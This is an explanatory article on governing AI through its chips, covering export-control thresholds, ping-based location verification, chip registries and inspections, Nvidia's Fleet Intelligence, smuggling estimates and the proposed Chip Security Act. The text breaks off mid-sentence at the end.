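# Hardware-based compute governance and the lifecycle of specialised AI chips

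## AI chips and why governments look to them

Hardware-based compute governance is the attempt to govern artificial intelligence through the chips that do its computing. An AI chip is any data-centre processor that companies use to train or run AI models. Leading models need thousands of these chips, only a few firms make them, and each is a physical object that somebody has to buy, house, power and replace. Governments already restrict where the most powerful chips may go. Researchers have proposed going further by designing chips that help to confirm their own location, slow down without a valid licence, or produce signed records of their work. Whether such schemes can succeed depends partly on security engineering and partly on which kinds of chip companies buy and how long they keep them running.

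### What an AI chip does

An AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in grids called matrices. To answer a question, the chip takes the text in numerical form and multiplies it by one matrix after another. Each matrix multiplication consists of many identical steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion of these steps. Most of them don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can do thousands at once.

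Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one multiplication or addition of numbers that may have a fractional part. By convention, chip makers' data sheets and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a public collection of training figures, count a multiply-and-add step as two FLOP, so the example above takes two billion FLOP. The law uses both total FLOP, which measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip, and the two are easy to confuse.

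AI chips need fast memory as well as fast arithmetic. A model's weights are stored in memory, and the arithmetic units sit idle whenever the memory can't deliver data fast enough. AI chips therefore have stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor.

Training produces a model. The chips run examples through it, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly and repeat, often for weeks, with thousands of chips exchanging their adjustments over a fast network. Inference runs the finished model, whose weights stay fixed. A single copy needs relatively few chips, but a popular service runs many copies. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to inference and about half to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a dataset from a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI had earlier estimated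 that most of the research and training share in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produce released models. A rule that covers only final training runs would therefore miss most of a developer's chip use.

AI chips range from general to specialised:

- A GPU is a programmable parallel processor that can run almost any AI model and much other work, such as graphics and scientific simulation.
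- A programmable accelerator, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium, gives up some of that generality for lower cost or power but still runs many kinds of model.
- A chip for one model architecture has circuits that fit a single family of designs, such as the transformer behind most language models, and can load different weights within that family.
- A chip for one model has a particular finished model built into its circuits, so a different model needs a different chip.

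Everything on this list except the GPU counts as a specialised accelerator. The term "fixed-function chip" covers chips built for either one architecture or one model.

### Detectable, excludable, quantifiable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the usual case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, chiefly data and algorithms, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

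Large-scale AI is detectable because it takes so much equipment. Training and serving an advanced model typically requires tens of thousands of chips, in buildings up to several football fields in size, with heavy cooling and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. An owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding one also doesn't reveal which models run there, or whether it is used for AI at all.

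Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at once. By contrast, anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

The third property is quantifiability. Chips can be counted, and their makers publish their speed and memory. Sastry and colleagues go further and write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is true of the hardware but much less true of the computation done on it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty proposed mechanisms from an engineer's point of view and noted that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers to report how much computation they use in training.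 None of the three currently has an independent technical means of checking those figures.

Governments regulate the use of most products, and Sastry and colleagues expect that they will need to regulate the use of AI too, but doubt that this would be enough for the most severe risks. A copy of a finished model runs on comparatively little hardware, and thieves or adversary states can run copies too. Training happens earlier and in far fewer places, so an authority is more likely to notice it.

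### Few makers, few owners

Concentration strengthens all three properties. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at the more advanced production levels, and Samsung had the rest. The machines that print the finest circuits came from a single Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. These figures, which Sastry and colleagues collected from sources of 2020 to 2023, are now history, and the GPU figure leaves out chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Google's TPUs alone now amount to almost four million "H100-equivalents", by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). (The unit converts every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used GPU, by comparing peak speeds. Real performance varies with the task.)

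Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, with about a quarter of the world total. The tracking covers chips from five makers and misses some owners. The total is also growing quickly. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

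The developers of the best-known models rent most of their hardware from cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use, so a rule that binds the owner affects them only through their rental contracts.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad. Within China, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. This matters for the argument from concentration. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, reasoned that only a small number of allied countries would have to agree to put governance features into every cutting-edge AI chip. That works as long as the cutting edge stays in those countries. Ansari thinks this period is getting shorter, and that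 the missing mechanisms may take about as long to develop.

### How the law draws its lines

US export controls define a controlled chip by a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The factor of 2 is there because each step counts, by convention, as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that reaches 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that reaches 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

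A chip falls in the top control category if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres, so the second test covers small chips that are fast for their size. The list covers GPUs, TPUs and application-specific chips, so a specialised design does not by itself exempt a chip. High-bandwidth memory has a separate entry.

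Regulators can then treat chips differently according to their scores. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips that score under 21,000 and stay below a limit on memory bandwidth. These chips include Nvidia's H200.

A compute threshold applies to the total computation used to train a model, rather than to the speed of a chip. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A chip at the US performance threshold, running 300 trillion operations per second continuously, would need more than a thousand years to reach the EU's training threshold. Ten thousand such chips would need about 39 days, and longer in practice, because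 no training run keeps its chips at their theoretical peak.

Fixed thresholds quickly become outdated. Our World in Data reports that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Its highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 94 times the EU's threshold. Ansari mentions a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, but GPT-6 Astra's estimated total is more than nine times that. The Act allows the threshold to be updated but contains no formula for doing so.

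### Tracking, capping and certifying

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to sell an AI chip to a Malaysian company for a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which sets this requirement, names Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher risk that chips will end up elsewhere. Sales to companies that belong to an American group are exempt, on condition of monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

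Once the chip has arrived, an authority might want to track, cap and certify it. Tracking establishes where the chip is and who holds it. Capping limits how fast the chip can run, how many others it can work with, or how long it can operate without renewed permission, whoever holds it. Certifying produces evidence of what the chip has done that an outsider can check.

These are different jobs, as the Malaysian chip shows. If it never left the building but its owner rented it over the internet to a company from China, it would pass every location check. A cap would limit how much work the customer could do with the chip, but it would limit an innocent customer just as much. A certificate could show how much computing the chip did and with what software, but an inspector would still have to read the data centre's records to find the customer's name.

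If somebody unplugs the chip and ships it to another country, it does no work on the way, so there is nothing to certify. Tracking would at least show that the chip had stopped responding. A cap in the form of an expiring licence would take effect later, when the chip is started up there and its licence is not renewed.

Other authors divide the subject slightly differently. Ansari sorts mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. CNAS pairs verification with "operating licenses" and says both would need support from ownership records and, where necessary, physical inspection.

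### One chip from design to scrapping

The same chip passes through several hands before and after its time in Malaysia, and a rule could take hold at each point.

When engineers design a chip, they set its peak speed, and with it the export score. They also decide whether to include secure hardware for tracking, capping or certifying. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make such hardware secure enough. Nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip, but updates to firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, could add weaker versions of these functions to chips already on the market.

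At the manufacturing stage, US rules require a foundry or packaging firm that exports an advanced logic chip to presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. An approved designer can rebut this presumption by vouching for the chip's score. The manufacturer or an approved packager can sometimes rebut it by attesting that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule closed some of these routes for designers in countries that need a licence.

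Export licensing applies when a chip is sold. The sale is also a point at which the chip could be added to an international registry of AI chips, one of the illustrative policies listed by Sastry and colleagues.

During its first use, the chip comes under the new rule on remote access. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 TPP threshold, or about 570 chips at 21,000 TPP. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Recommendation systems for shops and social media don't count.

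Second use begins when the owner moves the chip to other work, takes on other customers or sells it. Under the rule, a change of use that takes a data centre over the threshold needs its own licence, and a transfer within Malaysia can need one too, even if the chip's current holder had no part in the original sale. In practice, though, the law relies on what each holder knows and declares, and by this stage the chip may be several owners away from anyone who dealt with the US government. Ansari sees a need for hardware mechanisms because export controls depend on assumptions about a chip after its sale that go beyond what anyone can verify.

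Finally, the chip is scrapped. If there is a registry, its keeper would have to remove the chip from it, and would want proof of destruction first, because a working chip that is no longer registered is easy to divert. If a recycler finds that the chip still works and resells it, that is another transfer, which may need a licence like the others.

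## Checking where a chip is

An export licence records where an AI chip is supposed to go, but it is harder to find out whether the chip went there and stayed. Chip designers often don't sell directly to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom could divert it. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described this chain in an interview with Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). By one estimate quoted there, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed only about a dozen schemes, so the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how many remain undiscovered.

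The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, relies on trade records, intelligence, tips, companies' own admissions and checks abroad. Location verification, which means checking by signal or inspection that a chip is where its owner says it is, would give BIS a more regular source of information. Most of the recent interest is in timing how long a chip takes to answer a message, which doesn't require a visit.

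### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification relies on landmarks, which are trusted servers at known addresses. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark generates a random number, called the challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other device holds, and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and confirms, with the matching public key, that this chip signed this number.
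4. The landmark calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. A machine closer to the landmark can't answer for the chip because it doesn't have the key. It could forward the challenge to the chip, but the message would still have to travel to the chip and back.

The signal makes the trip twice, so the limit is:

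distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and light needs just over 17 milliseconds for the round trip, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. It must be less than 1,500 km from the landmark, because light covers only about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds and the chip spends part of that time computing its signature.

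The deadline for ruling out a whole country depends on the country's nearest point to the landmark. The southern coast of Hainan, China's large southern island, is only about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply must arrive within about 13 milliseconds to exclude Hainan and the mainland. A 10-millisecond reply meets that deadline, but it doesn't place the chip in Malaysia, because a circle of 1,500 km around Singapore also includes Jakarta, Bangkok and Ho Chi Minh City. Each additional landmark gives another circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

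Most internet traffic runs through glass fibre, where light covers only about 200 km per millisecond. A system can assume either speed, with quite different results:

| Round-trip time | Farthest the chip can be, at the vacuum speed | Farthest the chip can be, at the fibre speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 17 ms | 2,550 km | 1,700 km |
| 26 ms | 3,900 km | 2,600 km |
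| 50 ms | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses measured internet delays to work through a hypothetical case in which a Japanese company has bought a controlled chip. If the chip is in Tokyo and the nearest landmark is in Osaka, the round trip takes 9.33 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which excludes China. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip takes about 48 milliseconds and the limit is 4,848 km. China is well within that range, which gives an investigator a reason to ask questions.

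If the check used the speed of light in a vacuum, it would flag the honest chip in Tokyo too, because the chip's distance limit would rise to about 1,400 km, enough to reach Shanghai. After a moderate amount of experimenting with real delays, Brass and Aarne thought such false alarms might occur in more than half of cases. Using the speed of light in fibre causes fewer of them, but a determined smuggler could in principle beat that check with a faster radio or laser link.

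A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because internet traffic rarely takes the straight route. By IAPS's figures, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. The remedy is to put landmarks close to where chips ought to be and connect them directly to the data centres' fibre. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe are far from the restricted countries, so several landmarks would probably be enough for each. In East Asia and Eastern Europe, one landmark might cover only a single large city and its surroundings. Seoul, for example, is about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so to rule out Qingdao a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 4 milliseconds if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in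 a vacuum, or 6 at their speed in fibre.

The method works on real hardware, at least roughly. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a timing test on a rented GPU, using measuring stations at published positions around the world. The times were consistent with the GPU's true location and ruled out nine of eleven false ones. The analysis discarded one of the 169 stations that answered, which had recorded a physically impossible time, apparently because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. Each station measures distance from its actual position, so somebody also has to check that the published positions are correct.

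### Delays, short cuts and the key

Anyone who controls the network around a chip can delay its replies by holding them back or sending them by a longer route. This makes the chip look farther away, which doesn't help an owner in Shenzhen whose chip has to get a reply to Singapore within 17 milliseconds. Added delay is a bigger problem if the authority wants to work out where a chip is, rather than where it isn't. In 2010 experiments by Gill and colleagues, which IAPS cites, such delays could shift a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Brass and Aarne therefore suggest a fixed deadline. The authority would treat any chip that misses it as possibly being in a restricted country, whatever the reason for the delay.

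A cheater can speed up a reply only within limits. Many location methods assume the delays of the ordinary internet, so traffic on a private line can arrive earlier than expected and make the chip look nearer than it is. Brass and Aarne found no published calculation of how much a cheater could gain this way. The possible gain depends on how far the assumed speed falls below the speed of light in a vacuum. It is largest in a system calibrated on ordinary traffic, smaller in one that assumes the speed of light in fibre, and zero in one that assumes the vacuum speed, though that last system also produces the most false alarms.

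The location check depends on the chip's key staying secret. With a copy of the key, a computer in Singapore could sign every challenge promptly while the chip itself worked in Shenzhen, and the check would give the wrong location even though its arithmetic was correct. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the protection of this key the main security issue for on-chip location checks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes attaching a guarded processor to each AI chip, makes a similar point. A location check needs only a chip that can reliably prove its identity, not the rest of that design, but better physical protection for the key would make the check much more trustworthy.

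The landmarks also need protection from tampering. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted the measured location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would give more precise measurements, but the Chinese state could gain access to them.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who owns the chip. Brass and Aarne expect even an imperfect check to deter a company that badly wants to avoid a scandal. It would probably also deter a shell company willing to spend money on deception but afraid of being caught. An intelligence service that doesn't care about being caught could defeat the check, though it would have to keep up the deception every day and would sometimes make mistakes. Brass and Aarne compare the check to a spam filter, which stops most junk mail but misses the sophisticated kind.

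Much of the disagreement about how ready ping checks are comes from differences in what they would be used for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends them against smuggling and reports that a rudimentary version has already worked on Nvidia's H100. The chips would need new or updated software, and BIS could ask exporters or users for a ping from time to time. Avellar's introduction to the report defines "near-term" as achievable in about a year. Scher and Thiergart consider treaties between governments and assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before the checks can be used for that purpose.

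Legitimate owners may worry about how much they would have to reveal. A ping normally discloses only a rough area. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an option that would disclose even less, in which the chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself, measures its own distance and then issues a signed statement that it is in a permitted area. The authority would then rely on the chip's own measurement, so both the chip's software and its key would need protection.

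### What CSET compared

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five categories of methods for checking where a chip is: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory-management software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning such as GPS, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and pings. Under the paper's criteria, a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

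Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some on verifiability or accuracy as well. GPS, for example, is far more accurate than a ping in the open, often to within a few metres. But IAPS notes that researchers have built a device that fakes GPS signals for about $200. Genuine signals also may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

To choose between the two remaining methods, inspections and pings, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is because every inspection requires staff time and travel, whereas an additional ping costs almost nothing once the servers are running, so the advantage of pings grows with the number of chips. However,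 the smugglers in these scenarios were simulated, and the team assumed how often real smugglers would fool the pings.

CSET concludes that the whole system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". That sounds like much more than Brass and Aarne's estimate of less than $1 million to set up a system and maintain it for several years. They based their figure on the cost of servers, assuming that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough, at $1,500 to $3,000 each to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. They called these calculations extremely tentative. At those prices, setting up 36 landmarks and running them for three years would cost between $270,000 and $810,000. The upper end leaves little money for writing and securing the software on the chips, keeping records of where millions of chips belong, or investigating alarms. Brass and Aarne's estimate was also for the narrower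 task of showing that a chip is outside restricted countries.

CSET has a larger system in mind, with central records, a separate operator for the servers, and inspectors who follow up suspicious results. These additions probably account for most of the gap. False alarms could easily become the largest item. If a system covered a million chips and 1% of them missed a deadline for innocent reasons, there would be 10,000 cases to explain, although many of those chips would be in the same buildings.

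Accuracy is another limitation. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Light in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a very small unexplained delay makes the result less accurate. IAPS cites algorithms with a median error under 10 km, but they were tested on networks with excellent landmark coverage.

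A chip's location also doesn't identify its user, as the example of the rented-out Malaysian chip showed. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the same objection about a GPU in Singapore. This limits how much location checks can help with rules on remote access, but it matters less for smuggling, where the question is whether the hardware has crossed a border.

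The CSET researchers think the shortcomings of location pings have had too little attention, and they don't present pings as a way to end smuggling. They expect pings to give investigators leads when chips appear outside their intended location, and to make smugglers spend money on getting round the checks. Some smugglers might give up as a result, but Feldgoise calls the size of that effect unknowable.

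They recommend that BIS at first let each responsible company use any method that meets the four criteria, so that industry can test different solutions. After a trial period, BIS could mandate the best methods or continue to let companies choose. They also recommend that a single body know where each chip is meant to be and remain responsible for checking it, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. A third party certified by BIS should run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, because a company that profits from selling chips has a conflict of interest when reporting them missing.

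### Inspectors, registries and declarations

The simplest source of information is the owner's declaration. It costs almost nothing and can cover chips of any age or make, including those with no secure key. A smuggler can lie, but a declaration commits the owner to a statement that others can test, and every other check needs such a statement to compare its results with.

A chip registry collects these statements. In the version IAPS describes, each entry might contain the chip's serial number or other identifier, the company that bought it, and the place or country where it is in use. Combined with pings, a registry makes it possible to check whether a chip is where it is registered, not just whether it is outside China. This check is harder to cheat, because a smuggler who can shift a chip's apparent location by a few hundred kilometres would need chips registered within that distance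 of their secret destination. There are few plausible places to register chips that close to a data centre deep inside China.

Registries go out of date when nobody reports a sale. CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. This would keep honest owners' records current, and a later check might expose owners who filed a false notice or none.

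Physical inspection is the oldest method and needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Inspections could start immediately, provided the owner and the host government allow them. An inspector can find chips that are switched off or disconnected, and can tell which building a chip is in. Inspections are difficult to carry out at scale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and the agency has many other goods to watch.

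Companies can also fool inspections by showing non-working replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere, as BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes. An inspector who only counts boxes would miss this. Having the servers switched on and asking each chip to sign a random challenge would expose the replicas, because they have no valid key.

On-site audits are also weaker when owners know the date in advance, because they can move incriminating equipment out or bring missing chips back in. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) raises this objection to the word "periodic" in the bill's provision for on-site audits. The bill would make location checks mandatory. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the practical objection doesn't depend on it. Rehman notes that nuclear inspections avoid the problem by being random or at short notice.

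The methods depend on one another. Declarations supply the registry's entries, pings check them cheaply and often, and inspectors check chips when a ping has failed or can't reach them. CSET likewise recommends using inspections to supplement pings, mainly to follow up leads.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia confirmed that the tool's data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

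By November 2026, Fleet Intelligence had become an instrument of export control. In a statement on 30 November, Nvidia described it as a secure tool that customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the US, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, to use it. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that the company had previously opposed tighter controls.

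The software combines operating data from the servers with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. *Near-Term Verification Methods* likewise reports that Nvidia confirmed it was developing a location check based on delays to servers that it runs. Nvidia's arrangement departs from CSET's advice because the seller of the chips operates the landmarks, and the customer under suspicion operates the software at the other end. The signatures limit what a dishonest customer can fake, but an outside regulator still has to trust Nvidia's servers and reporting.

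Coverage is partial. Nvidia says the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but the estimated number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is over four times that. Voltgrid News points out that the company has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it applies to, or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. As announced, the rule also leaves out companies that buy servers for their own use, so a smuggler could pose as one.

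Location checks also depend on a chip's age. Voltgrid News relays a report that Fleet Intelligence relies on signed statements, which Nvidia supports only on its recent Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. That would exclude the older H100 and H200. The limitation may come more from Nvidia's product than from the hardware, since the early ping prototype ran on an H100, and Brass and Aarne thought a firmware update could probably add the function to existing Nvidia and AMD chips. Until somebody issues that update and owners install it, checking where older chips are depends on declarations and inspections.

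### Switched off, resold or offline

A chip being smuggled to China doesn't reply to a landmark, but neither does one that is switched off, broken, in a warehouse or scrapped. The authority therefore needs to set how long a chip may go without answering before its owner has to account for it. A short limit means investigators will spend their time on faults such as failed power supplies, while a long one gives a smuggler weeks to move the chip and sell it.

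IAPS counts a chip that stops reporting as suspicious, and suggests that regulators watch groups of chips with the same buyer or shipping company. Patterns within a group make missing reports easier to interpret. If three chips out of a thousand stop reporting over a few months, they have probably failed, but if all thousand stop in one week, the owner has either had a serious accident or moved them. The rule works only for chips that the authority knows about. If somebody diverts a chip before its first check, it has no reporting history, and only a sales record or registry entry would show that it should be reporting.

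Resale is technically easy to handle because the key stays in the chip, so the same ping works for the new owner. A change in the chip's usual reply time suggests that it has moved, although a data centre that switches to a different network provider can produce the same effect. Keeping the registry accurate is harder. If a company in Malaysia sells a thousand chips to a firm in Indonesia, with any licence it needs, and neither side updates the registry, the checks will flag an honest buyer. The checks will also miss a sale in which the chips stay in the same building but pass to a company that BIS would never have approved, because the replies will arrive exactly as before. CSET's proposal for a single responsible body deals with the first problem and helps with the second only if somebody reports the sale.

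Some owners have good reasons to keep chips off the internet, such as secret government work. They might connect the chips briefly whenever BIS asked for a check, but that would prove only where the chips were at that moment. Another option is to put a landmark inside the building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a very close landmark can be highly precise, and that another guarded chip could serve as one. But someone would have to make sure that the landmark isn't moved, and if nothing at the site may connect to the outside, an inspector would have to check it in person.

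A smuggler can also keep chips offline. A stolen GPU in Shenzhen can train models at full speed on a closed network without contacting a landmark, so pings can't reveal that it is in China. The authority will have, at most, the missing chip's serial number, the date of its last reply and the name of its last known buyer. This may be enough for BIS to refuse that buyer's next order or open a case against the reseller, but it won't affect the missing chip unless the chip was built to slow down or stop when its location can no longer be verified.

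## The dispute over requiring location checks by law

Nobody has a good count of how many controlled AI chips end up in China. CNAS estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand for 2024, with a median of 140,000. To see how much the undiscovered share matters, suppose exposed schemes accounted for 50,000 chips. The total would be 100,000 if investigators catch half of all smuggling, and 500,000 if they catch a tenth.

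Epoch AI's figures for Google imply a world total of roughly 16 million H100-equivalents or more. Chinese companies openly hold about 5% of these, which would be at least 800,000. The estimated 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 together might increase that by about half, while 10,000 would increase it by only about 1%.

Prosecutions give a firmer lower limit on smuggling, if the charges hold up. In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, according to Fortune (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not name Supermicro itself in the case. The authorities also say they disrupted attempts to smuggle 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s.

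In another March case, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is over $280,000 each, far more than a single GPU costs, so the 600 were probably servers. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, the price was about $35,000 per GPU. At that price, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case would buy around 70,000 GPUs, half of CNAS's median estimate for a whole year.

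Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has changed his position on whether the company's chips are being diverted. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of any diversion and pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes (Caro, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). In a written submission, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

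A seller can supply smugglers without knowing it. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for 18% of its revenue but sent less than 2% of its shipments there. Companies use Singapore to centralise their invoices, so the difference is not itself evidence of smuggling. But it means Nvidia's sales figures by country were a poor guide to where its chips went.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

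The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would make exporters responsible for finding out where their chips are. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a much longer text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill.

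The June text would give the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern".

The permitted mechanisms include pings, periodic audits at the buyer's site, and periodic attestations by a company that all its chips are accounted for. The attesting company must be American-based or one that Commerce considers reliable. An American company that attests would have to keep secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might only have to sign a statement, while a little-known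 local firm might have to answer pings.

The Act covers the export-control classes for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). These classes include high-scoring specialised accelerators as well as GPUs. The June text excludes chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, and chips inside the United States. The duty arises only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so a chip already in Malaysia that stays there with the same owner would face no new requirement.

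If the Act became law on 1 January 2027, the June text would give Commerce these deadlines:

- End of July 2027: a report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose.
- Late September 2027: draft regulations.
- 1 January 2028: the final rule.
- 1 January 2029: a study of whether the mechanisms need strengthening, repeated annually for three years.
- Two years after each study: any stronger requirement that follows from it, which could mean January 2031 for the first.

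Rehman objects that some of the Act's deadlines are longer than Rehman's own AI timelines. The deadlines are upper limits, though, so Commerce could move faster.

Commerce could also record where each covered chip is and who uses it, and require anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chip to supply that information. The final rule could require companies to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Each later study would have to assess what stronger methods would cost, whether they would slow the chip or create new security holes, and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat them at scale.

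Several of these provisions are weaker than those in the original bill, whose wording is visible in the marked-up draft of July 2025:

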